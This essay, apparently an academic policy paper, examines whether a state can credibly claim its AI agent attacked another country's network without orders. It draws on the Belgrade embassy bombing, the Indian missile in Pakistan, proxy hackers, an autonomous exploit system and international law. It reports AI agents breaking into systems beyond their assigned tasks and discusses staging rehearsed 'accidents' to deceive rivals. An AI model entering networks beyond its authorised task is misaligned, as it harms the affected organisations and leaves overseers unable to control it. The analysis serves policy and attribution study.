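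Both governments reasoned from the number of errors. Pickering thought there were too many for a plot, while Chinese officials thought there were too many for an accident. The errors were connected, which weakens the Chinese argument. One outdated address caused several checks to fail at once. The campaign also struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days, so even a rare failure had many chances to happen.

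But Pickering also overstated his case. A conspirator who knew that the databases were out of date could have supplied a single false location and relied on the normal reviews to miss it, without causing all the other errors. The officer in the port example relies on a weakness in much the same way, by giving a vague order while knowing from rehearsals what the agent will do.

Another fact fits both stories. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for the US Congress, notes that this was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign. That looks like a special operation to a suspicious reader. Tenet's more ordinary explanation was that the CIA had never put together such a target package by itself before and had no written procedure for doing so.

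The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999), which China could not have seen at the time and which has since been declassified in part, supports the American account. In it, Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, discuss the bombing on May 8. Blair says that "these things happen", and Clinton replies that he had said the same. Neither hints at a hidden purpose. The record is good evidence that Clinton did not order the strike, but it does not rule out a plot that nobody had told him about.

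The evidence as a whole favors an accident, but not everyone outside China accepted that. In November 1999 the British newspaper The Observer reported that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying messages for Serbian forces. American and British officials denied the report.

### What the payments and punishments achieved

The two governments agreed on July 30, 1999 that the United States would pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and it paid on August 25. American officials called this a "voluntary humanitarian payment", and Dumbaugh explains that they chose "voluntary" to avoid acknowledging legal liability. In December the United States agreed to pay another $28 million for the embassy building, if Congress approved the money. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that demonstrators had done to American diplomatic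 buildings, on condition that the $28 million was paid.

Dumbaugh also reports that the December agreement presumed China would stop demanding explanation, apology or punishment, but the demands resumed in April 2000. On April 8, the United States told China the results of its review of who was to blame. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reports that the CIA had fired one mid-level employee and warned or reprimanded six others. China's Foreign Ministry said the Americans had told it of eight employees. The Independent reported that the CIA also commended the officer who had raised doubts. On April 10, China again rejected the explanation and demanded that the United States bring "the perpetrators" to justice. American officials said the matter was closed.

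The United States could not fully meet the demand for punishment while maintaining that the bombing was an accident. It punished carelessness, but if "perpetrators" meant people who had attacked the embassy on purpose, then by the American account there were none. The reprimands were also weak evidence of an accident, because a state hiding a deliberate attack could punish a mid-level employee too. A lawyer defending one of the reprimanded men complained that they were scapegoats for a failed system, and a Chinese official could have used the same word to argue that the real culprits had escaped.

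Payment was also weak evidence that a strike was accidental, because a guilty government might pay as readily as an innocent one, particularly if it could do so without admitting liability. The payments were still worthwhile because they compensated victims and settled a dispute about property, but they changed few minds about the cause.

It is uncertain how closely China's public disbelief matched its leaders' private views. Wu cites a senior Chinese officer as saying the leadership believed the bombing was intentional. *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (Scobell and Wortzel 2005) summarizes a study in which Paul Godwin describes a prolonged negotiating strategy meant to win concessions without a permanent rupture. These accounts are compatible, since a government can sincerely disbelieve an explanation and also benefit from saying so. Wu thinks Beijing may have reached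 its conclusion too soon.

In September 1999 a Chinese spokesman said the atmosphere between the two countries had improved somewhat, but repeated the demand for punishment. Twenty years after the attack, an American army officer who taught Chinese politics at West Point wrote in War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade* that people in China still largely regarded the bombing as deliberate.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan

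At 6:50 p.m. on March 9, 2022, a supersonic missile came down near Mian Channu, a town in eastern Pakistan, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Foreign Office urges international community to take notice of incident*. It was a version of the BrahMos, a cruise missile that India had developed with Russia. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that this missile was unarmed and hit neither civilians nor a military target.

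India said nothing in public for two days. Pakistan announced the incident first, and on March 10 it summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad to protest. India's defense ministry acknowledged the launch on the evening of March 11 in a three-paragraph statement, quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*. The ministry said that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and expressed relief that nobody had died. The government had ordered a high-level inquiry.

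The statement also said "it is learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, without saying when India had learned it. An innocent government might well need two days to find out what had happened, but it could have reported the launch first and explained it later. By waiting until Pakistan had spoken, India lost the credit it might have gained by calling early. India probably couldn't have hidden the launch for long anyway, since the missile was lying in a Pakistani district.

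Pakistan replied on March 12 with a list of questions. It asked why India had not shared information immediately and had acknowledged the launch only after Pakistan announced it (Asia News Network, 2022). It also asked what safeguards India had against accidental or unauthorized launches, Dawn reported. The sharpest question, in Business Recorder's *Supersonic missile*, was whether the missile had really been handled by India's armed forces or by "some rogue elements".

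Either answer to that question would have reflected badly on India. Either the armed forces had been in charge and had lost control of a missile during maintenance, or someone else had been in charge and India's custody of its weapons was in doubt. Pakistan may have asked partly to embarrass India, but the question was fair, and China had suspected the same thing in 1999.

Pakistan's main demand was a joint investigation. Its foreign ministry told the Indian envoy that an internal inquiry was not enough because the missile had ended up in Pakistan (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*). On March 15 the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, asked the UN Security Council to press India to agree to a joint investigation (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan urges UNSC to press India on holding joint-probe on missile fiasco*, 2022).

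India never agreed to a joint probe. That August it announced the findings of its own inquiry, held three air force officers responsible and dismissed them. It had first blamed a technical malfunction. Both explanations could be true, since careless maintenance can cause a malfunction, but India had not given Pakistan a way to check either. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident*, called the measures "totally unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate" and repeated its demand for a joint probe.

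### Demands that fit an accident and demands that don't

China and Pakistan each asked for an explanation and rejected the one they received. The United States supplied a detailed account with maps, a chronology and several admissions against its own interest, while India's first account was three paragraphs long. The extra detail seems to have done little to persuade China, and it gave China more specific claims to dispute. It may have mattered more to other audiences. Amnesty International, for example, criticized the American error but praised the United States for investigating, compensating victims and disciplining staff.

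China told the United States to investigate itself and then rejected the result. Pakistan refused from the start to rely on an Indian inquiry and demanded a joint one. That was a better design, because a joint team could have questioned the maintenance crew and examined the launcher. It was also much harder to grant, because India would have had to show a nuclear-armed rival how it stored and launched one of its most advanced missiles. A state asked to open its hacking unit to a joint inquiry would have similar reasons to refuse.

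Many of these demands did not depend on whether the act was deliberate. An accidental strike also calls for an apology, an investigation, compensation and better safeguards, and international law has its own rules on assurances and reparation. At the Security Council on the night of the bombing, China's representative said that NATO must take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", according to the United Nations (1999). An affected state can demand all of this immediately, before deciding whether it believes the claim.

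Corrective measures also have some value to a rival that disbelieves the explanation. After the bombing, the United States updated its databases, required its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and promised to ask other governments where their buildings were. These measures made a second accident less likely, and officials could not easily have blamed an old address if American bombs had hit a Chinese embassy again. Likewise, a state that says its agent entered a port's network without orders could add that network to a list of forbidden networks that its software enforces, and let the affected state test the block.

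### Restraint without belief

Pakistan did not fire back, although it had not accepted India's explanation. China did not use force either, but it retaliated by suspending talks and tolerating violent protests. Holding back and believing the claim are separate decisions, and a simple calculation shows why.

Let q be the probability, in the affected state's view, that the act was deliberate. Let D be the benefit of retaliating against a deliberate act, mostly by discouraging another. Let A be the harm done by retaliating against an accident, and E the expected cost of escalation, which the state risks in either case. Retaliation is worthwhile only if

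qD > (1 − q)A + E, or equivalently q > (A + E) / (A + D).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 10, A is 4 and E is 2. The threshold is then 6/14, or about 43 percent, so a state 80 percent sure of its rival's guilt would retaliate. If E rises to 12, the threshold becomes 16/14, more than 100 percent, so the state would hold back even if it were certain that the act was deliberate.

Pakistan's position in 2022 was probably close to the second case. The missile killed nobody, so there was less to punish, and a military exchange between two nuclear powers could have been catastrophic. Pakistan's restraint is therefore weak evidence about what it believed. A state that mistakes such restraint for acceptance of its claim may be surprised if the next accident kills people and the rival government faces more pressure to respond.

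The formula also shows how a claimant can encourage restraint without proving its innocence. If the affected state can verify that the claimant has withdrawn the agent, it has less need to retaliate to prevent another attack, so D falls and the threshold rises. Withdrawal helps to some extent even if the claimant was lying, because the claimant has given up a weapon it could have used again.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

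The most obvious difference is that an agent leaves no wreckage. In 2022, the wreckage mattered because it showed that the missile carried no warhead, which made a deliberate attack less plausible. There is no similar reassurance when an agent has only explored a network. An agent that copied a file could later use the same access to stop the port's cranes, and the port's logs cannot show that it would not have done so.

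Wreckage, however, may be little help in establishing intent. Nobody disputed whose bombs had hit the embassy. Their accuracy showed that the crew had hit the building it was aiming at, as the United States readily agreed. The argument was about why someone had chosen that building. The evidence for that was in offices in Washington, just as the evidence about an agent would be in the claimant's instructions, settings and messages.

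Investigators could rerun an agent on a copy of the port's network to see how often it repeats the attack, which nobody could do with the events that led to the strike on the embassy in spring 1999. However, a rehearsed attack would pass that test too.

Speed is a more serious difference. The missile could do no more damage after it landed, and another launch would have been visible as a separate event. Copies of an agent can act again within minutes, possibly before the two governments have spoken. China waited almost six weeks for Pickering's briefing, and Pakistan waited five months for India's findings. A port could not leave its network open for that long on a promise alone. It could disconnect the affected computers, change its passwords and block the agent's known routes without deciding who was to blame. These steps make it easier for a government to delay retaliation than it is when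 the government expects another missile.

Finally, the two strikes differ in the role people played. Officers chose the embassy's coordinates and approved the strike, so the United States could explain the bombing by describing what each of them had believed. In that respect, the bombing resembles the accident with the mock port. The missile launch, as India first described it, is closer to an agent acting with no order at all, although India eventually dismissed three people over it.

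After an AI incident, there may be no officer who chose the port. The claimant could still discipline the people who set the agent's permissions or ignored an alarm, and stop using the model, but a rival looking for a perpetrator might see these steps as evasion. China had trouble believing that a series of people could destroy an embassy without any of them intending to, and the claimant would be asking its rival to believe that a machine had made the decisive choice.

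## Hackers a state says it does not control

Governments accused of hacking can use an older excuse, that private citizens did it on their own initiative. Like the claim that an AI agent acted without orders, this accepts that the attack happened but denies that the state ordered it. But a state that blames independent hackers doesn't have to admit that it owns whatever carried out the attack. If blaming hackers already works well, an AI agent adds little for a state that wants to deny an attack.

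### The attacks on Estonia in 2007

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the center of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Russia protested, and riots broke out in the city. On the evening of April 27, junk traffic began to flood Estonian websites. The attacks lasted about three weeks and at times made the sites of ministries, newspapers and banks unreachable.

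Some of the traffic came from ordinary people who copied commands from Russian-language forums and ran them at the times given there. Much of the rest came from botnets, networks of computers that hackers control without the owners' knowledge. These computers were in many countries, so their addresses were little help in identifying who was directing them. Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, said that some of the attacks had come from Russian government addresses. A Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that the state was involved and said that addresses can be faked. By September Estonia's defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, acknowledged that he could not be certain the Kremlin had managed the attacks.

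Estonian prosecutors had meanwhile asked Russia, under a legal assistance treaty between the two countries, to help identify suspects. Tikk, Kaska and Vihul recount in *International Cyber Incidents* (2010) that Russia refused on the ground that the treaty did not cover the request. The refusal does not prove that Russia ordered the attacks, since it might have refused merely out of anger about the memorial. But helping would have been an easy way to support its denial. Russia would only have had to send police to question some private citizens, whereas a state that blames its own AI agent may have to open a secret hacking unit to inspection to support its claim.

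An Estonian court convicted one person, Dmitri Galushkevich, a 20-year-old student who lived in Estonia. It fined him about $1,600 for attacking the website of the prime minister's party.

In March 2009 Konstantin Goloskokov, an activist in the Kremlin-backed youth movement Nashi, told the Financial Times that he and some associates had carried out cyberattacks on Estonia two years earlier. He described the attacks as a kind of protest and said he had acted on his own initiative. His confession supports Russia's denial, because a named person took responsibility and said he had no orders from officials. But it did not settle the question, because it also fits the suspicion that officials encouraged the attacks. A Kremlin-backed movement could have acted on a hint without receiving an order.

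### Putin's patriotic hackers

On June 1, 2017, journalists asked President Vladimir Putin about Russian hackers and foreign elections. Putin compared hackers to artists who wake up in a good mood and start painting. He suggested that patriotic hackers might read the news about relations between states and join the fight against those who speak badly of Russia. He added that the Russian state did not do such things.

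In July 2018, US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the Democratic Party and others during the 2016 election. Russia denied it, and the case has never gone to trial. Still, American investigators had linked named officers to the kind of operation that Putin's remark might have explained away.

The remark was also almost impossible to check because it identified no hacker or attack. A no-orders claim gives investigators more to check because it identifies an agent and an operator.

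Few hackers are entirely independent or entirely under orders. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that governments may direct or influence the criminals they shelter, and that criminal groups sometimes include state hackers moonlighting for money. The claim that nobody ordered an attack can be true in any of these arrangements, even when the government knew the attack was coming.

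### Denials that hardly anyone believes

In The Cipher Brief's *The Problem with Proxies*, Rob Dannenberg, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs, gave the usual reasons for using proxies, including plausible deniability, low cost, little political blowback and little legal recourse for the victim. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, says one attraction of proxies for Russia is that few rules of international law are directed at non-state actors.

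Historians have questioned whether the deniability was ever very plausible. Cormac and Aldrich's *Grey is the new black* (2018) traces the idea to a 1948 order of the US National Security Council. The order defined covert operations as those whose American sponsorship would not be evident and which the government could "plausibly disclaim" if they came to light. Yet in 1961 American newspapers discussed the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. In the 1960s, Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser knew enough about Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen to send a Christmas card to the people running it.

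Cormac and Aldrich therefore separate whether a state's role is apparent from whether the state acknowledges it, two questions that the 1948 order treated as one. British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it and "deniable" if there was real evidence but ministers could still deny it in public. Many well-known covert operations were apparent but unacknowledged, and governments kept using them because they were useful. An open secret can show resolve to a rival without forcing the rival to respond. When dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, for example, the lack of official acknowledgment helped defuse the crisis.

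Cormac and Aldrich draw on historical cases, nearly all of which are known because the secret got out, and they concede that other operations may have stayed hidden. These cases therefore show that an implausible denial can be useful, but not how often plausible ones succeed.

On this view, a no-orders claim could work without convincing anyone. The government whose port has stopped might privately think its rival is lying and still say publicly that it has received an explanation, so that both sides can avoid a fight. But a state that makes this claim acknowledges a role, and the sponsor's refusal to do so is the one thing Cormac and Aldrich found in all their cases.

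The no-orders claim more closely resembles the denial that governments have used at home. The political scientist Gregory Treverton, quoted by Cormac and Aldrich, wrote that early American covert action was meant to let the government deny involvement or, failing that, at least deny that the president was involved. Officials could then punish a "rogue elephant" for exceeding its authority. A state that blames its AI agent is making the second denial to a foreign government, with software in place of the disobedient official.

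An accused state may also prefer to say nothing definite. According to Brown and Fazal's *#SorryNotSorry* (2021), states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them. They refuse to comment or issue "non-denial denials", statements that sound like denials but are not. The Chinese foreign ministry's reply in August 2026 that an American accusation "lacks factual evidence" could be read as a non-denial denial, since it disputes the proof. Brown and Fazal argue that such ambiguity lets a state keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that it was responsible. A state that remains a suspect may look capable and dangerous, whereas one that says its agent acted without orders admits the capability but looks careless rather than determined.

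A leader may care more about opinion at home than about the rival's opinion. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that covert action supports the stories a government tells about security threats to the audiences whose support keeps it in power. Patriotic hackers fit such a story well because they suggest that people love the country and hate its enemies, while a program that escaped from its operators is harder to boast about.

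The political scientist Justin Canfil argues in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer benefit the states that sponsor it. Using a proxy protects a state only if the victim would blame the state for an attack by its own hackers but not for the same attack by the proxy. That protection shrinks as investigators get better at tracing attacks and governments become more willing to accuse a sponsor without complete proof. The sponsor still runs the risk of using hackers it doesn't fully control.

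In an earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil proposed a model for judging whether a state was behind an attack. Analysts often treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state carried it out. Canfil objected that this overlooks states that help outside hackers or delegate attacks to them, and looked instead at which states had the capacity and incentive to delegate. A government can reason similarly about an AI agent by asking who would have gained from stopping the port's cranes, even if it doesn't have the transcript.

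States still use proxies, which is a difficulty for Canfil's argument, though they may do so for reasons other than deniability, such as cost or access to skilled people. An essay published by E-International Relations suggests another explanation for Russia's behavior: better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response, and Russia has adapted by exploiting the ambiguity of operations that others can identify but it never acknowledges.

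### What an agent offers that a hacker does not

Human hackers can make it harder for a state to deny involvement in an attack. After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, a court convicted Galushkevich, and Goloskokov told a newspaper about his part in them. A hacker can also defect, demand more money or boast about the attack. An AI agent can do none of this, and its operator can delete it.

Using an agent also reduces the number of people who need to know about the attack. Hundreds of forum users took part in attacks like those on Estonia, and a reporter could have tried to find any of them. In the port example, one officer could watch the agent break a mock port, then write the vague instruction, and might tell nobody why.

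A government that blames its software can now cite the 2026 break-ins by companies' AI agents. Before then, the claim would have sounded desperate. The published accounts of those break-ins would also help a lying government stage a convincing accident.

These advantages have limits. People around the agent, such as the officer, the technicians and the model supplier's employees, can still defect or talk. An agent's work also normally leaves a transcript, whereas a group of volunteers in a chat room may not leave one. Deleting the transcript looks suspicious, and an innocent claimant that did so would have destroyed its best evidence.

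Cormac and Aldrich warn that operations which rely on ambiguity are less precise and more likely to have unintended consequences. The officer who gives an agent a vague order may want it to stop a harbor's cranes but leave the fire alarms working. Adding "leave the safety systems alone" to the instructions could protect the alarms, but an investigator who read that line would see that the officer expected the agent to break something. Without it, the agent may do far more damage than anyone wanted. With a human proxy, the officer could set such a limit in a private conversation.

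### Google's report of a fully automated attack

A state could also say that no person approved the attack. This might be true and still be no defense, as a case Google published on November 16, 2026 illustrates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals and other attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. Its main example is a system that Google's researchers called exploit_agent.

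The system continuously compared the code of widely used software before and after security updates. It used the differences to identify the flaw an update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). It targeted computers whose owners had not yet installed the update. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the system could attack without seeking human approval or further instructions.

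But somebody had clearly set it up to attack. Its configuration file contained an instruction to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there, not in a chat. API keys are codes that give a program access to an AI service. Otto also reports scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, hidden programs for controlling a website. One script erased the webshells of rival attackers. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), researchers also found victims' stolen data on the server, and the operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

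"Without a human in the loop" therefore describes how the attack ran, not who started it or why. The operator had in effect given a standing order to attack anything found to be vulnerable. If a government's cyber agency ran such a system, an official could truthfully say that nobody had chosen a particular French newspaper as a target or approved the break-in. An affected state should ask whether anyone had ordered attacks of that kind.

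Like exploit_agent, the agent in the Medicare break-in did not need anyone's approval to act. But OpenAI had given that agent a research task, while the operator of exploit_agent had built a system for breaking into computers. Google could see this because the operator had left the server exposed. Matthews reports that such tools often leave recognizable traces, but traces on a victim's computer are unlikely to include the configuration file.

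The attribution is also weaker than some headlines suggest, because it rests on Russian-language comments in the code and Google did not name a group or a state. Information Age says a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it or both. Attackers can also plant such comments. If France accused Russia, Moscow could combine the old excuse with the new one by saying that private hackers ran the system and that it picked its own victims.

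### What the no-orders claim costs a liar

A guilty state would have to compare the no-orders claim with simply denying everything. Let P be the punishment it faces if the affected state concludes that it attacked on purpose, and let a be the chance that the affected state traces the attack to it. A flat denial then has an expected cost of aP. The no-orders claim has a certain cost, M, for the apology, the compensation, the inspection and the embarrassment of having lost control. If the affected state believes the claim with probability b, the claimant also risks the full punishment with probability 1 − b. The claim is cheaper than the denial if

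M + (1 − b)P < aP, or equivalently a + b > 1 + M/P.

As an invented example, suppose P is 10 and M is 3. If the affected state is 50 percent likely to trace the attack and 50 percent likely to believe the claim, the expected loss is 5 from a denial and 8 from the claim, so a liar would deny everything. If the affected state is 95 percent likely to trace the attack, the expected loss from a denial rises to 9.5 and the claim becomes the better option.

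The claim is therefore most tempting for a state that expects to be caught or already has been. Once a reaches 1, b only has to exceed M/P, which is 30 percent here. A government could deny everything at first and blame its agent only once the evidence against it was overwhelming, but that sequence should itself reduce b. An affected state could say in advance that it will give little weight to a no-orders claim that follows a denial.

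The same arithmetic could give an honest government a reason to hide a real accident. If nobody is likely to trace the agent, the government loses less by staying silent than by apologizing. An affected state that wants to hear about accidents should therefore be careful about what it adds to M. Compensation costs an honest claimant as much as a liar. Inspection is a better test because it mainly threatens a claimant with something to hide, such as the rehearsals on the mock port. An honest hacking unit would still have secrets to lose, though.

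Repetition makes the claim less believable. Suppose a careful operator has a serious accident about once every ten years, and accidents happen independently. The chance of three or more in two years is then about one in 870. An affected state that received a third apology in that time could reasonably reject the explanation that a careful operator had bad luck.

The rival state could not yet conclude that the attacks were deliberate. If a careless operator has one serious accident a year on average, the chance of three or more in two years is about 32 percent. Accidents can also share a cause. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported, for example, involved an internet connection left open by mistake. But a state that keeps claiming its agent acted without orders has to present itself as increasingly incompetent to avoid looking guilty. Whether the attacks were deliberate or accidental,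 its rival has good grounds to demand that it stop using the agent.

### Blaming a company or a public model

A state might avoid most of these drawbacks by saying that the agent belonged to somebody else. If it blames a private company in its own country, the claim resembles the one about patriotic hackers, except that a company has an address, employees and records, and the state can usually compel it to cooperate. A refusal like Russia's to help Estonia would be a warning sign, because a government that denies any part in an attack but will not investigate the company is protecting somebody.

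A government that does want to investigate has several ways to do it, including a lawsuit. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of disregarding public safety and not being open with the public. OpenAI cited its technical report on the incident in its defense. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which might show whether a government agency had asked for the attack. A rival could still doubt the court's independence, or suspect that the company had acted as a proxy and accepted the blame in return for government contracts.

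An openly available model or tool makes it easier for a state to hide its role. Otto reports that Google saw attackers use CAIRN and PentAGI, two open-source hacking frameworks, against an American aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. Anyone can download such software, so identifying it gives investigators almost no evidence of who used it. exploit_agent could also run partly on models hosted on the operator's own machines, and no outside company would then have a log of those sessions.

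A state that says "somebody used public software" is making an ordinary denial. It admits no ownership, has no transcript to hand over, and offers neither compensation nor inspection. For a state that can still conceal its role, this is a much better excuse than claiming that its own agent acted without orders. Cheap and capable public agents may therefore add more to deniability by hiding the operator than by giving an identified operator something to blame.

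A state could also say that thieves had used its account. Matthews reports that criminals have broken into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems there, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges for a single day. The attacked state can partly check this claim. A state whose account really was stolen should have records of unfamiliar logins, and may well have disputed the bill before anyone accused it of an attack.

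### Experiments on blaming machines

How much a state gains by falsely claiming that its AI agent acted without orders depends heavily on whether people would excuse a state for harm its machine caused. As of early December 2026, no published survey experiment or wargame appears to test this for a case in which one state makes that claim after its agent acts against another state. The closest research is on autonomous weapons.

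In Walsh's survey experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), people judged who was responsible when a military operation went wrong. Some of them read about weapons that selected and attacked targets without direct human input. They still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed its designers and programmers. This suggests that using an autonomous weapon may spread blame to more people without removing it from leaders. But respondents were judging the use of a weapon that leaders had chosen to deploy, and the survey did not ask whether they would believe a rival government that said it had never ordered an attack.

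*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which players acting for the United States, China and other countries confronted one another with largely autonomous forces. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. This implies that a rival may treat the decision to let a machine act alone as a deliberate threat, which would make it harder for a state to excuse an attack by saying its AI acted without orders. One game cannot show how often this would happen, and this one did not compare different excuses for the same attack.

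A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the same attack on a port to everyone and vary only the accused state's reply. The state would flatly deny the attack, blame independent hackers or say that an AI agent acted without orders. Researchers could then ask how strongly each person supported retaliation, and repeat the test with an ally as the accused state instead of a rival. About 400 people per group would normally be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Officials would be more informative subjects than the general public because they would decide whether to believe the accused state's account, but they are much harder to recruit in such numbers.

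## What the law of state responsibility makes of the claim

If a state's own military unit was running the agent, "nobody ordered it" is almost never a legal excuse. The law of state responsibility determines when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. The standard statement of its rules is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding customary law. Chinese and European experts also relied on them in GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), so rivals could probably agree on the framework even while disputing the facts.

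Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Lawyers use "attributable" more narrowly than investigators do, to mean that the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

### An agent run by a military unit

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does counts as an act of the state, and a military hacking unit is a state organ. Article 7 makes the state responsible even if the organ exceeded its authority or ignored its instructions, as long as it acted in its official capacity. The state would therefore be responsible even if an officer sent the agent into the port against a general's written orders.

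The rule exists partly because orders are hard to prove. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2007) quotes the Spanish government, which wrote in 1898 that any other rule would end up authorizing abuse, because there was usually "no practical way of proving" whether an official had acted on orders.

The Commission's main example is the Caire case. Two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. The claims commission would have reached the same result even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

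A state is not responsible for what its officials do as private individuals. The Commission adds that the distinction between official and private conduct matters less when misconduct recurs, because the state should then have known about it and stopped it. A government apologizing for the same hacking unit for the third time would therefore gain little by calling the unit's conduct private.

The telephone call also fills a gap in the port's evidence. Traffic from a government server does not by itself make an attack the government's act, according to *Scenario 05*, a worked example from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. But the official has now said that the agent belonged to their government. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice gave special weight to senior officials' statements that went against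 their own state's interest.

### Tool or disobedient official

The articles cover organs, persons and entities, and an AI agent is not obviously any of these. Many lawyers avoid the problem by treating the agent as a tool. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* takes this view of AI-enabled hacking systems. The relevant conduct is then the officer's decision to launch the agent, which Article 4 covers. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) agree in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that autonomy changes nothing here, because Article 4 does not depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act.

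Governments have taken a similar position in the UN talks on AI weapons, which began in 2016 according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). In 2019 they adopted the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, raises a difficulty with this view. The Commission's articles presuppose human conduct, and a soldier who nominally supervises a system too fast to follow may contribute no meaningful conduct. Boutin usually finds the human conduct in the earlier decisions to adopt the system, deploy it and set its limits. If a future system could evolve and act beyond human control, the link to those decisions might be too weak to support attribution. That argument would be hard to make about the port, where somebody chose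 the agent's goal, tools and access.

The alternative is to extend Article 7 and treat the agent like a disobedient official. In the ordinary case the state is responsible on either reading, but the two readings give different results if a third country hijacked the agent. If the agent is a tool, it was the hijacker's tool at the time, and the claimant would be responsible at most for guarding it badly. If it is more like an official, the nearest comparison is an official who took a bribe. The Commission treats taking a bribe as a form of exceeding authority under Article 7, so the claimant might still be responsible to the port's government. A claimant that blames a hijacker would therefore want the agent to count as a tool.

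Nayak and colleagues also propose treaty language that would, perhaps unintentionally, give the no-orders claim more legal force than it has now. A state would be responsible for harm its autonomous system did within the limits of its authorization. It could escape by showing both that the system scored above a threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the operator can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time there is to intervene. With the paper's illustrative settings, the threshold works out as

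T = 0.7π + 0.28

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the system's target set really is civilian. If the set includes a commercial port, π is 1 and the threshold is 0.98, which no system in the paper reaches. But suppose a hacking unit authorizes only targets that are very likely military, so that π is 0.3. The threshold falls to 0.49, and the best-scoring real operation in the paper, at 0.66, would pass. If that unit's agent then stopped the cranes at a port that was never on its list, the state could meet both conditions and owe nothing. Under Article 7 as it stands, it would be responsible.

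### Why force majeure rarely helps

The official might argue instead that no one could control the agent any longer. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The standard example is a storm that blows a military aircraft across a border.

Under the article's two exceptions, a state cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it accepted the risk. Both weaken the claimant's case. The agent was in the port's network because the claimant had launched it. After so many companies reported break-ins by their agents in 2026, a government could hardly say it had not foreseen an agent leaving its assigned task.

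The plea is more plausible if a third country took over the agent through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have known about. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the claimant must compensate the port for its losses.

### An agent run by a contractor

Suppose a private firm ran the agent for the claimant's cyber agency. If national law gives the firm governmental powers, such as the power to carry out intelligence operations, Article 5 treats what the firm does under those powers much like the conduct of a state organ. Article 7 then applies, and the lack of orders is again no excuse.

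An ordinary contractor falls under Article 8, which makes a state responsible for a firm's conduct if the firm was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in the Nicaragua case. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that did not make it responsible for all their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

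When acts go beyond a state's instructions, the Commission asks whether they were "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". If the agency had hired the firm to copy shipping data from the port's network, and the agent broke the scheduling server while copying, the damage looks incidental. If it had hired the firm to test the claimant's own ports, and the agent entered systems in another country, the state has a good defense. The Commission says that a state does not generally assume the risk that outsiders will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the firm ignored a particular instruction.

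The instructions an agent received can therefore decide a case involving a contractor, but they hardly matter when a military unit was in charge. This difference gives governments a reason to outsource their riskiest agents. The port's government should ask to see the firm's contract as well as the transcript, because the contract may show that the agency chose the targets or could stop the operation at any time.

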